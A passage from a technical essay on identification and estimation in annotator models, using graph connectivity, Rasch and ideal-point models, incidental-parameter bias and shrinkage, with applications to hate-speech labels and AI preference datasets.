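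The exclusions also favour the assumption, because Kennedy and colleagues removed annotators whose answers were much more random than the model predicts. Many of these annotators were probably careless, but someone with a considered but unusual view of which comments are hateful would look random too.

### Two reliabilities of 94%

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments and 0.94 for the annotators. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that isn't due to error. At 0.94, a typical standard error is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the estimates, so the labels appear to separate strict annotators from lenient ones quite well.

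Annotators can disagree even when reliability is high. The reliability for annotators is high only if their severities differ, and it would be close to zero if they all had the same severity. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the original answers, alpha was below 0.5 for all ten questions.

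The 94% figure is probably also too high. The model treats an annotator's ten answers about a comment as independent after accounting for severity, hatefulness and difficulty, but an annotator who misses the comment's sarcasm may get all ten wrong. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that treated these answers as a bundle would estimate reliability more accurately. For example, if ten answers carried as much information as three independent ones, the error share would rise from 0.06 to 0.20 and the reliability would fall to 0.80.

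Reliability also cannot rule out a bias that all annotators share, as Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*. If all annotators mistook a dialect for disrespect, the model would attribute the resulting difference in ratings to the comments.

High reliability is not evidence that the graph is connected. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for the program that Kennedy and colleagues used, explains that disconnection does not affect standard errors or model fit. Two separate sets of annotators could produce the same 94% reliability, so the network check was necessary.

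### Language models on the human scale

The reference comments can also link new annotators, human or not, to the old ones. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the survey about all 70 reference comments. They fixed comment hatefulness and question difficulty at the values estimated from humans, then estimated each model's severity.

All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they reported hate more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference between those two roughly triples the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

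However, a single severity describes these models poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's severity to vary by question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Reversing the order of the questions divided GPT-OSS 120B's odds of a higher answer by 1.84. Every model also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than its overall severity implied. Each model's severity is therefore an average over a particular set of questions, comments and prompts. Shared items link the two groups, as they do senators and survey respondents, but the groups may not treat those items alike.

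Sachdeva and Boudol also used a larger set of comments to estimate a separate scale from the models' answers. It ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but placed the questions about violence and genocide much further from the milder ones. To show both scales together, they aligned them at the sentiment question. One shared question is enough to align two additive scales, but if models and humans treat that question differently, the error shifts every other comparison.

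### Why connection is enough in the additive model

For a single yes-or-no question, the log-odds of reporting hate are $\theta_j-s_i$. The following example adapts a small dataset from Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*:

| Annotator | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | – | – |
| B | yes | no | – | – |
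| C | – | – | yes | no |
| D | – | – | no | yes |

Each of the four annotators reported hate in one of two comments, but they form two components, so these equal rates don't establish that all four are equally severe. As with Dan and Eve earlier, adding 2 to the severities of C and D and to the hatefulness of comments 3 and 4 leaves the log-odds unchanged. C and D may be just like A and B, or they may be much more severe and have received much more hateful comments.

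To prove the general rule, take two sets of parameters that give the same log-odds for every label in the data. Let $a_i$ be the change in annotator $i$'s severity between the two sets, and $b_j$ the change in comment $j$'s hatefulness. If annotator $i$ labelled comment $j$, the log-odds can stay the same only if

$$b_j-a_i=0.$$

The change is therefore equal at both ends of every edge, and so at any two nodes joined by a path. In a connected graph, all the parameters must change by the same constant, so the differences between annotators stay the same. In a graph with several components, each component can have its own constant, as the example shows. So under the additive model, all severities are comparable exactly when the graph is connected.

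If the graph is disconnected after all the labels are collected, the analyst has to supply the missing constants. According to Linacre, the analyst can assume either that the groups of annotators are equally severe on average or that their comments are equally hateful on average. Random assignment makes either assumption reasonable, though some people will still have been luckier in their assignments than others. Winsteps recommends trying both. It is better to check that the graph is connected while labels are still arriving, because planning links doesn't guarantee them. Linacre gives the example of judges who are supposed to change partners every session but, without supervision, keep the same ones.

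### Connected data without finite estimates

An annotator who reports hate in every comment has no finite estimate of severity. Whatever value the analyst tries, a lower one makes the answers more probable. A less obvious problem can occur even if everyone labels everything and gives a mixture of answers, as in another of Linacre's examples:

| Annotator | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
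|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | no | no | no |

Annotators A and B always said yes to comments 1 and 2, while C and D always said no to comments 3 and 4. If the analyst lowers the severities of A and B and the hatefulness of comments 3 and 4 by the same amount, the log-odds don't change for A and B on comments 3 and 4 or for C and D on comments 1 and 2. The other eight answers become more probable. The analyst can repeat this without limit, so the likelihood has no maximum, a situation psychometricians call a Guttman split.

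Yes-or-no data form a graph, with an arrow from the annotator to the comment for each yes and from the comment to the annotator for each no. Finite estimates exist exactly when one can follow the arrows from any node to any other. In the table, arrows lead from A, B and comments 3 and 4 to the other four nodes, but none lead back, so finite estimates do not exist.

Such splits are easy to miss. Linacre describes scores for 80 Olympic figure-skating performances in which every judge gave the top five at least 58 out of 60 and the others at most 58. The software needed over 700 iterations, when about 20 is normal, and Linacre didn't notice the reason for ten years.

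This problem comes from the particular answers, not from a failure of identification. If annotators could relabel their comments without limit, reversals would eventually appear, since every probability in the model lies strictly between 0 and 1. But the problem occurs often among annotators who label few items. Someone with two evenly balanced items will give the same answer to both half the time, while the chance of 26 identical answers on 26 such items is about one in 34 million. A prior or penalty produces a finite estimate in either case, but for an extreme annotator it also determines how extreme that estimate is.

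### How strong is the link?

A graph's diameter depends only on shortest paths, so it doesn't show whether the graph is connected by a single label or by thousands. Treating the graph as an electrical circuit gives a better measure of how strongly it is connected. Each label is a wire whose conductance is the information the label carries, $w=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. The conductance is at most 1/4, so each wire has a resistance of at least 4.

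The graph Laplacian $L$ is a matrix with one row and one column per node. Each diagonal entry is the total conductance of the wires at a node, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the conductance between two nodes. For two annotators who share one evenly balanced comment, with the comment in the middle row,

$$L=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the additive model, each label depends only on the difference between its two ends, and as a result $L$ is also the information matrix for all the severities and hatefulness scores together. Let $e_a$ be the vector with a 1 for node $a$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $L^+$ be the pseudoinverse of $L$, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because $L$ doesn't have one. The large-sample variance of the estimated difference between nodes $a$ and $b$ is then

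$$R_{ab}=(e_a-e_b)^\top L^+(e_a-e_b),$$

which is the effective resistance between them. Between separate components it is infinite. Otherwise the usual rules for circuits apply, so resistances add along a path, and parallel paths reduce the total. The two annotators above are two wires apart, which gives a resistance of 8 and a standard error of $\sqrt8$, or 2.8.

Return to the five annotators and six items from the start, after Cleo's new label had joined them in a chain. Ada and Eve are eight labels apart. If all the labels are evenly balanced, the resistance between them is 32 and the standard error 5.7, so the link is almost worthless. Now let Eve label item 1 instead of item 6. The chain closes into a ring, with a path of two labels in one direction and eight in the other. The resistance falls to

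$$\frac{8\times32}{8+32}=6.4,$$

and the standard error to 2.5. The number of labels is still ten, although item 6 now has none.

A bottleneck limits precision in the same way. If a single label connects two large groups, the resistance between them is at least 4 and the standard error at least 2, however many labels there are within each group. An anchor set removes such bottlenecks. When all annotators label the same six evenly balanced comments, the resistance between any two of them is 8/6 and the standard error about 1.2, whether there are ten annotators or ten thousand. But each label on an anchor item is one fewer for a new item. (These standard errors come from a large-sample formula, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting the error from a handful of labels.)

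### Counting unknowns in an ideal-point model

In an ideal-point model, items also have free discriminations, and a connected graph is no longer enough. With $n$ annotators, $m$ items and $d$ dimensions, the numbers of unknowns, after subtracting the conventions of scale, are

$$\underbrace{n+m-1}_{\text{additive}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{dn+(d+1)m-d(d+1)}_{\text{ideal-point}}.$$

Each annotator-item pair in the data supplies one equation, so there must be at least as many pairs as unknowns.

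Take four annotators, three items and one dimension, so that there are 12 possible labels. The additive model has six unknowns, and any six labels that connect the seven nodes will determine them. The ideal-point model has $4+6-2=8$ unknowns, so it needs at least eight labels. Whether eight are enough depends on where they are:

| Annotator | Items labelled in a design that works | Items labelled in a design that fails |
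|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1 | 1, 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

In the design that works, we place A at 0 and B at 1 by convention. For each item $j$, A's log-odds are $-\alpha_j$ and B's are $\beta_j-\alpha_j$, which together determine $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. C and D's locations are then each determined by their one label, provided the items they labelled have nonzero discrimination.

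The other design also has eight labels and a connected graph, but six of those labels come from A, B and C labelling items 1 and 2. These six labels cover only five unknowns (three ideal points and four item parameters, minus two conventions), so one is redundant. The other two labels are not enough to determine the three remaining unknowns, which are item 3's discrimination, its threshold and D's location. If D's log-odds on item 3 differ from A's, D can be anywhere on the line except at A's location, since item 3's discrimination can adjust to compensate.

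### Rigid frameworks and incomplete matrices

The same thing happens to frameworks of rods and joints. In a plane, $n$ joints need at least $2n-3$ rods to be rigid, so five joints need at least seven. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (Singer and Cucuringu, 2009) gives an example in which four joints have all six possible rods between them and a fifth joint is attached by a single rod. The framework has seven rods, but the fifth joint can still swing because the first four joints needed only five rods, which makes the sixth redundant.

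Singer and Cucuringu use the comparison to study when the known entries of a matrix determine the missing ones. The log-odds in an ideal-point model form such a matrix, with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Each entry is the inner product of $(u_i,-1)$ and $(\beta_j,\alpha_j)$, so the matrix has rank at most $d+1$.

Their theory leaves both vectors free, while the ideal-point model fixes one coordinate at −1. To allow for this, the analyst can add an imaginary item for which every annotator's entry is known. Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012), in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, give the number of degrees of freedom in an $m\times n$ matrix of rank $r$ as $r(m+n-r)$. With $r=d+1$, one extra item and its $n$ known entries subtracted, this becomes

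$$(d+1)(n+m-d)-n=dn+(d+1)m-d(d+1),$$

the same count as before.

In a rank-one matrix, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so taking logarithms of the absolute values turns the products into sums. Singer and Cucuringu show that the smallest patterns of observed entries with a unique completion are trees, which are connected graphs without a redundant edge, so the connectivity rule applies here too. *Obtaining error-minimizing estimates and universal entry-wise error bounds for low-rank matrix completion* (2013) points out that the recoverable entries are easy to identify from the graph in rank one, but not in higher ranks.

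An ideal-point model has a rank of at least two, so the analyst needs a numerical test. Singer and Cucuringu's version takes three steps:

1. Choose random values for all the ideal points, discriminations and thresholds.
2. Build a matrix with one row for each annotator-item pair in the design. The row contains the derivatives of that pair's log-odds, which are $\beta_j$ for the annotator's location, $u_i$ for the item's discrimination and −1 for its threshold.
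3. Compute the rank. If it equals the number of unknowns, the design passes. If it is lower, some parameters can move without changing any log-odds in the data.

Király and colleagues prove that, with probability one, whether the known entries determine a missing one depends only on the rank and the positions of the entries, so random values are enough. An analyst can therefore test an assignment of items before anyone labels them. Király and colleagues also analyze each entry separately, so the test can show which comparisons a design supports even if the design doesn't identify the whole model.

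Passing the test shows that the parameters can't move continuously, but there may still be several separate solutions. Singer and Cucuringu give a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of rank two in which one missing value (and its mirror image) could be either 3 or 3.4. "With probability one" also excludes special cases that real data can come close to. If A and B in the design that works had nearly the same views, their labels would technically identify the items but measure them very imprecisely.

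### An annotator's first $d$ labels

An ideal point has $d$ coordinates, and each label supplies one equation. If the item parameters were known, $d$ labels with linearly independent discriminations would be just enough to locate the annotator. But for almost any other values of the item parameters, some location would fit those $d$ labels equally well. So only labels beyond an annotator's first $d$ can help identify the item parameters.

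If every annotator labels $k$ items, with $k$ at least $d$, there are $n(k-d)$ equations left for the items, which have $(d+1)(m-d)$ unknowns. Identification therefore requires

$$n(k-d)\ge(d+1)(m-d).$$

By count alone, the hate speech corpus easily satisfies this condition in one dimension. The six reference labels leave five equations per annotator, more than 55,000 in total, while the discriminations and thresholds of 70 reference comments amount to only 138 unknowns. An analyst could use these comments to locate the annotators, then use the annotators' positions to estimate the two parameters of each original comment. Four people labelled each original comment, so the estimates for any one question would be identified but very rough.

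With two labels per annotator, a one-dimensional model of $m$ items needs at least $2(m-1)$ annotators. Even with enough annotators, having so few labels from each can bias the item estimates. In two dimensions, estimating an annotator's location takes both of that annotator's labels, which leaves none for estimating the items. If the ideal points are fixed effects and there are more than two items, no number of such annotators can identify the model.

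## Two labels per rater: the incidental-parameters problem in the Rasch model

A connected graph is enough to identify the Rasch model, even if each annotator gives only two labels. Joint estimation, the most direct way to fit the model, picks the ideal points and thresholds that together make the observed labels most probable. But with two labels per annotator, the joint estimate of the difference between two thresholds converges to twice the true value as the number of annotators grows.

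### Neyman and Scott's problem

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures $n$ objects twice each to find the variance $v$ of its instrument's errors. It doesn't know the true size of any object, so maximum likelihood uses the mean $\bar x_i$ of the two readings instead. The estimated variance is then

$$\hat v=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\left[(x_{i1}-\bar x_i)^2+(x_{i2}-\bar x_i)^2\right]=\frac1{4n}\sum_i(x_{i1}-x_{i2})^2.$$

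The difference between two readings has variance $2v$, so the estimate converges to $v/2$. The readings lie closer to their own mean than to the true size, which makes the instrument look more accurate than it is. Measuring more objects does not remove this error, because each new object adds another unknown size along with its two readings.

The sizes are incidental parameters, like the free ideal points in the Rasch model. The instrument's variance and the thresholds are structural parameters, the term Fan, Tang and Shi (2018) use in *Partial Consistency with Sparse Incidental Parameters* for parameters shared across the data.

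### Two items and a free ideal point for everyone

Suppose every annotator labels the same two items, and a positive label means choosing the more cautious response. The analyst wants to know the gap between the thresholds, $\delta=\alpha_2-\alpha_1$, which is really 1. To keep the example simple, put 10,000 annotators exactly midway between the thresholds. Each of them has a 62% chance of a positive label on item 1 and a 38% chance on item 2, so the expected results are:

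| Item 1 | Item 2 | Annotators | Ideal point under joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2,350 | $+\infty$ |
| positive | negative | 3,875 | midway between the thresholds |
| negative | positive | 1,425 | midway between the thresholds |
| negative | negative | 2,350 | $-\infty$ |

As in the hate speech model, the estimated ideal points of annotators who give the same label every time go to plus or minus infinity. In that limit, both of the labels they gave have probability 1 whatever the thresholds are, so these annotators don't affect the estimated gap.

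For an annotator with one positive label, the most probable ideal point makes the expected number of positive labels equal to one. Writing $F(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic curve,

$$F(\hat u-\alpha_1)+F(\hat u-\alpha_2)=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\hat u=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}2.$$

Both thresholds are $\delta/2$ away from this midpoint. If $n_{10}$ annotators gave their one positive label to item 1 and $n_{01}$ gave it to item 2, the log-likelihood is

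$$2n_{10}\log F(\delta/2)+2n_{01}\log F(-\delta/2).$$

It is highest when $F(\delta/2)$ equals the share of these annotators who chose item 1, which gives

$$\hat\delta=2\log\frac{n_{10}}{n_{01}}.$$

The true probabilities of the two mixed patterns have the same denominator, so for an annotator at any location $u$ their ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{positive, negative})}{P(\text{negative, positive})}=\frac{e^{u-\alpha_1}}{e^{u-\alpha_2}}=e^{\delta}.$$

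As the number of annotators grows, $n_{10}/n_{01}$ converges to $e^\delta$ and the joint estimate converges to $2\delta$. If the true gap $\delta$ is 1, 73% of the annotators with one positive label give it to item 1 and 27% give it to item 2, and the joint estimate is 2.

In the example, joint estimation correctly places the annotators with one positive label. The bias comes from excluding the other 47%, who gave both items the same label. Among all annotators, 62% gave item 1 a positive label, which is the right share for a gap of 1, but the share rises to 73% among those who labelled the items differently. Joint estimation treats this selected group as an ordinary sample and therefore estimates a gap of 2.

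The same thing happens with any number of items if each annotator labels only two. An annotator who labels item $j$ positively and item $k$ negatively contributes $2\log F\left((\alpha_k-\alpha_j)/2\right)$ to the log-likelihood. Apart from the factor of 2, this is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are half the thresholds. Those scores converge to the true thresholds as each pair gains annotators, so the estimated thresholds converge to twice their true values. More labels per annotator reduce the bias. If everyone labels the same $m$ items, a common rule of thumb is that the estimates are too large by a factor of about $m/(m-1)$, which is an error of 20% for six labels and 4% for 26.

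### Conditioning on each annotator's total

Under the Rasch model, the probability of an annotator's labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$ is

$$\frac{\exp\left(us-\sum_jy_j\alpha_j\right)}{\prod_j\left(1+e^{u-\alpha_j}\right)},\qquad s=\sum_jy_j.$$

The labels and the ideal point appear together only in the product $us$. Once the analyst knows the total $s$, the way the positive labels fall among the items contains no further information about $u$. Conditional estimation therefore uses the probability of the labels given their total:

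$$P(y\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(-\sum_jy_j\alpha_j\right)}{\sum_{z:\,\sum z_j=s}\exp\left(-\sum_jz_j\alpha_j\right)}.$$

The ideal points cancel, leaving only the thresholds. When a rater gives one positive label across two items, the probability that it falls on item 1 is $F(\delta)$. The estimate of $\delta$ is therefore $\log(n_{10}/n_{01})$, which is 1.00 in the example, with a standard error of 0.03. This is exactly half the joint estimate.

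Conditioning requires no assumption about the distribution of views, and it works even if cautious annotators receive different items from everyone else. However, annotators whose labels are all positive or all negative contribute nothing, and the method does not estimate anyone's ideal point.

With many labels per annotator, the sum in the denominator becomes slow to compute. Nguyen and Zhang (2022), in *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory*, ran a standard conditional-estimation program on a million film ratings. It took 43 hours, and its predictions were slightly worse than chance, which suggests numerical failure more than a flaw in the method itself. With two labels per annotator, the sum has at most two terms, so the difficulty doesn't arise.

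The method does depend on equal discriminations. In an ideal-point model, the ratio of the two mixed patterns is

$$\frac{P(\text{positive, negative})}{P(\text{negative, positive})}=\exp\left\{(\beta_1-\beta_2)u+\alpha_2-\alpha_1\right\},$$

and $u$ cancels only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. Suppose the thresholds are equal but the discriminations are 2 and 0.5. Among annotators at 1 who gave one positive label, 82% gave it to item 1. Among those at −1, only 18% did. The observed share now depends on who the annotators are as well as on the items.

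Even knowing the discriminations would rarely help, because the analyst would have to condition on the weighted total $\sum_j\beta_jy_j$. When the weights are unequal, usually only one pattern of labels produces each total, so conditioning on it would leave no variation in the labels to estimate from. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) notes a similar obstacle when the discriminations belong to annotators instead of items.

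### Averaging over the population

Marginal estimation treats the ideal points as random effects drawn from a population distribution $G$. As Fan and colleagues recount, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that maximum likelihood estimates of structural parameters are consistent when the incidental parameters come from a common distribution. Unlike conditioning, marginal estimation also works with unequal discriminations, provided the design identifies them.

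The estimates depend on $G$. When Nguyen and Zhang simulated people whose locations had a standard deviation of 2 and ran a marginal estimator that assumed 1, the estimated thresholds didn't converge to the truth. This test is harsh because analysts can usually estimate the spread from the data. In the two-item example, a normal distribution with a free spread can match the frequencies of all four patterns, so marginal estimation gives the same gap between thresholds as conditioning. A wrong shape for $G$ is harder to detect when each annotator gives only two labels.

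Random effects also require that an annotator's ideal point be unrelated to which items they label. *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004) calls the equivalent assumption in economics "unpalatable". If cautious annotators tend to choose medical prompts, for example, a marginal estimator's item parameters for those prompts will partly reflect the annotators' caution.

Adding a penalty to joint estimation makes its error much smaller but doesn't remove it, because the method still uses one best location per annotator, while marginal estimation averages over all the plausible ones. Suppose the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, so the true gap is 1, and the population is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the analyst subtracts the matching penalty, $u_i^2/2$, from each annotator's log-likelihood, the joint estimate of the gap converges to about 0.88, compared with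 2 without the penalty. The penalty gives finite locations to annotators who label both items the same way, so they influence the estimate again. This reduction in error matters for systems such as Community Notes that rely on penalties.

### When joint estimation becomes consistent

Joint estimation works if the number of labels per annotator also grows. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) credits the original result to Shelby Haberman, who proved consistency in 1977 for the case where everyone answers every item and the numbers of people and items both go to infinity.

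Peng and colleagues extend this to sparse data. Each of $n$ annotators labels each of $m$ items with probability $p$, and $m$ and $n$ grow at comparable rates. If $p$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\log n/n$, a joint estimate exists with high probability, and the largest squared error among all the parameters is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{np}.$$

With substantially fewer labels, random assignment would leave some annotators or items with none. At this minimum rate the error bound is constant, so the number of labels per annotator must grow faster than $\log n$ for the bound to shrink to zero.

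With 10,000 annotators and 10,000 items, $\log n$ is about 9, so the theorem requires about 9 labels each, times a constant it doesn't specify. This is a large improvement on an earlier theorem that Peng and colleagues discuss, which would need many more than 300 labels each. But "sparse" in this literature rarely means two labels per person. When Peng and colleagues tested confidence intervals in simulations with 1,000 people and 1,000 items, the sparsest design had about 69 labels per person, and the 95% intervals covered the truth 93% to 95% of the time. Their real data come from Riiid, an education dataset in which people answered an average of 260 out of 10,000 questions, and they analysed a subset with a density of 59%. They leave open what happens when annotators vastly outnumber items.

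### Estimating items from pairs of labels

An analyst who only wants the item parameters doesn't need the number of labels per annotator to grow. Yang and Ma's random-pairing estimator works as follows:

1. Randomly divide each annotator's labels into pairs, using each label at most once.
2. Discard the pairs in which both labels are positive or both are negative.
3. Treat each remaining pair as a comparison between two items, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons.

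The second step removes the ideal points, as conditioning did in the two-item case. Because no label appears in two pairs, the comparisons are independent, which makes the error easier to analyse.

Yang and Ma need only an average of two labels per annotator ($mp\ge2$), plus enough labels per item. The number per item, $np$, must be at least of order $\log^3n$. The largest error in any threshold is then at most of order

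$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{np}},$$

and no method can do much better, since the best possible error is of order $1/\sqrt{np}$. The limit on accuracy is therefore the number of labels per item. If an item has only four labels, the analyst can't learn its threshold accurately, however many annotators label other items.

One of their simulations comes close to the case of two labels per annotator. It had 10,000 annotators and 20 items, and each annotator labeled each item with probability 0.1. Annotators averaged two labels, but about 39% had none or one and contributed nothing. The 95% confidence intervals still contained the true threshold 95.1% of the time. Each item had about 1,000 labels, far more than items get in most preference datasets.

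Random pairing loses some information because it ignores comparisons between labels in different pairs, so Yang and Ma also repeat the random division several times and average the results. With 50 items and an average of five labels per annotator, the averaged version performed about as well as an older method that uses every possible pair, and better than a spectral estimator. They applied random pairing to 1,000 people's answers to five questions from a law school admission test. The question that the fewest people got right had a 99% interval of 0.83 to 1.39, above those of the other four.

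Nguyen and Zhang's spectral estimator uses a random walk on the items. The walk moves from item $j$ to item $k$ with a probability proportional to the number of annotators who labelled $j$ positively and $k$ negatively, so it tends to move towards items with high thresholds. If the counts match their expected values, the long-run share of time the walk spends on item $j$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha_j}$. For two items, the estimated threshold difference is again $\log(n_{10}/n_{01})$.

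If annotators label on average at least on the order of $\log n$ items each, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) is of order $\sqrt{m/(np)}$, which is the best possible rate. With a small, fixed number of items, Nguyen and Zhang's bound depends instead on $np^2$, the expected number of annotators who label both items in a given pair. With 10,000 annotators and $p=0.1$, about 1,000 label each item but only about 100 label both items in a pair. Nguyen and Zhang prove that with two items, no unbiased estimator that uses only the cases where an annotator's two labels differ can improve on this dependence. This is consistent with Yang and Ma's result, because their condition $mp\ge2$ requires every annotator to label both items when there are only two.

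The estimators differ less on real data than the theory might suggest. In Nguyen and Zhang's test on 20 million film ratings, the spectral, marginal and joint estimators predicted held-out responses almost equally well. The spectral estimator identified five of the ten highest-rated films, while the marginal estimator identified three and the joint estimator one. The other methods tended to favour films with a few very high ratings. These results don't directly test for inflated gaps, because doubling every threshold leaves the ranking of items unchanged.

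### Small chambers

The Rasch model treats annotators and items symmetrically, so if a fixed group of annotators labels a growing number of items, with only two labels per item, joint estimation doubles the differences between annotators. The US Supreme Court decides many cases but has only nine votes on each, so the rule of thumb suggests that joint estimation under the Rasch model would inflate the differences between justices by about 12%.

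Most existing ideal-point estimators perform well when voters and bills are both numerous, but important applications involve small chambers. In *Small Chamber Ideal Point Estimation*, Peress (2009) develops an estimator for this setting that avoids the incidental-parameters problem. In *Ideal Point Estimation with a Small Number of Votes*, Bailey (2001) deals with too few votes per legislator, which is closer to the situation of most annotators. Bailey treats the ideal points as random effects and uses covariates, such as party, to add information missing from the votes.

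Londregan (1999), in *Estimating Legislators' Preferred Points*, goes further and argues that models that estimate legislators and proposals together, without assumptions about the proposals, are not identified because votes are granular. A few votes allow only a few possible estimates, as with Ada's two labels earlier, while true ideal points vary continuously. In the terms used here, this is a lack of precision rather than of identification, and it applies just as much to annotators.

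Londregan solves this by modeling the agenda, replacing each proposal's free parameters with assumptions about where proposals come from. For preference labels, item parameters could depend on both the text and the models that wrote the responses.

### A limit on precision

Good estimates of the items don't guarantee good estimates of the annotators. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this for a regression in which a few observations have their own unknown shifts. Their method estimates the shared coefficients consistently, but no method can estimate the nonzero shifts consistently, however much data there is, even if the coefficients are known. Likewise, an annotator's parameter can't be estimated consistently from a fixed number of labels.

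Suppose the analyst knows the item parameters exactly. A discrimination of $b$ multiplies the Rasch model's limit of 1/4 per label by $b^2$, so the information that $k$ labels carry about an ideal point is

$$I_k\le\frac{kb^2}{4}.$$

If the population is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, this limits every estimator, including those that use the population distribution. By the van Trees inequality, a version of the usual information bound for quantities drawn from a known distribution, the mean squared error over the population is at least $1/(1/\tau^2+kb^2/4)$. The best possible reliability, here the share of the variance in true ideal points that the estimates can explain, is therefore

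$$1-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+kb^2/4}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+4/(kb^2)}.$$

With $b=1$ and $\tau=1$, this is simply $k/(k+4)$:

| Labels per annotator | Lowest standard error from labels alone | Best-case reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

A reliability of 0.9 would take 36 labels. Doubling the discrimination has the same effect on reliability as quadrupling the number of labels, so two labels with $b=2$ could reach 0.67. In several dimensions, the labels have to be shared among the directions. In two dimensions, with $b=1$ and the same spread, two labels can achieve an average reliability of at most 0.20.

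These limits assume that every item is evenly balanced for the annotator who labels it, which an analyst can't arrange without knowing the ideal points. Suppose instead that everyone labels two items with thresholds at the population mean. The best estimate of an annotator's ideal point is then −0.70, 0 or +0.70 for zero, one or two positive labels, respectively, and the reliability is 0.29.

### What shrinkage can and can't do

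The usual response to scarce labels is shrinkage. The analyst replaces an individual estimate $\hat u_i$, whose error variance is $V_i$, with

$$\omega_i\hat u_i+(1-\omega_i)\bar u,\qquad\omega_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_i},$$

where $\bar u$ is the population mean. If $V_i$ is at its minimum of $4/(kb^2)$, the weight $\omega_i$ equals the best-case reliability. At two labels, the individual estimate would then get a third of the weight and the population mean the rest.

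Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on reward models, mainly using PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 annotators to convert its rewards into that person's scores. The slope shows how strongly an annotator's scores respond to the reward, and the offset shows how generously they score overall. Raj shrank both towards the population average.

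With one line for all annotators, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each annotator reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3, a total improvement of 8.58%. Shrinkage mattered more when ratings were scarce. Shrunken lines predicted better than the common line with five or more ratings per annotator, while unshrunken lines needed about 20 to match it. With around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common one.

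However, the model still ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly. An upward-sloping line changes the predicted scores but not which of two responses scores higher, and only one annotator's line sloped (slightly) downwards. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which gave a gain of 7.46% when shrunk alone, but an offset cancels when two responses are compared. PEBS therefore shows that shrinkage can correct for how people use a rating scale, but it doesn't recover differences in which responses they prefer. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain and the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes this to the data violating the method's assumption that random effects are normally distributed.

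Covariates could in principle supply information about raters that the labels lack, as party does in Bailey's approach, but PRISM has no covariate as informative as party. Raj compared the annotators' slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance.

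Shrinkage also can't recover the true order of annotators who have given equally informative labels. It multiplies their estimates' distances from the mean by the same weight, which changes neither the order of the estimates nor their correlation with the true ideal points. It does help when some annotators have many more labels than others, because it keeps the noisiest estimates from looking like the most extreme views.

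Much of the error from shrinkage falls on annotators with unusual views. In the example with three possible estimates, an annotator at +2, who is more cautious than about 98% of the population, gets an average estimate of only 0.54. In PRISM, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of annotators, and Raj recommends a separate audit of minority annotators when rare views matter. A histogram of the shrunken estimates would also make the population look too uniform. In the same example, their standard deviation is 0.54, compared with 1 for the true ideal points.

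## Anonymous preference labels: what one or two labels per person reveal about a population

Two labels can't locate an annotator, and a histogram of shrunken estimates makes a population look too uniform. An analyst who wants to know how much people disagree can instead estimate the distribution of views without locating each annotator. How much this reveals depends on whether the analyst knows which labels came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers, so each label might as well come from a different person.

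### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose half of the anonymous labels on an item favour the first response. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what this leaves open. In their model, an annotator of type $z$ has no preference on the item with probability $a(z)$, and a fair coin then decides the label. Code a label as $+1$ for the first response and $-1$ for the second, and let $m(z)$ be the average label that type $z$ gives. Three numbers then describe the item:

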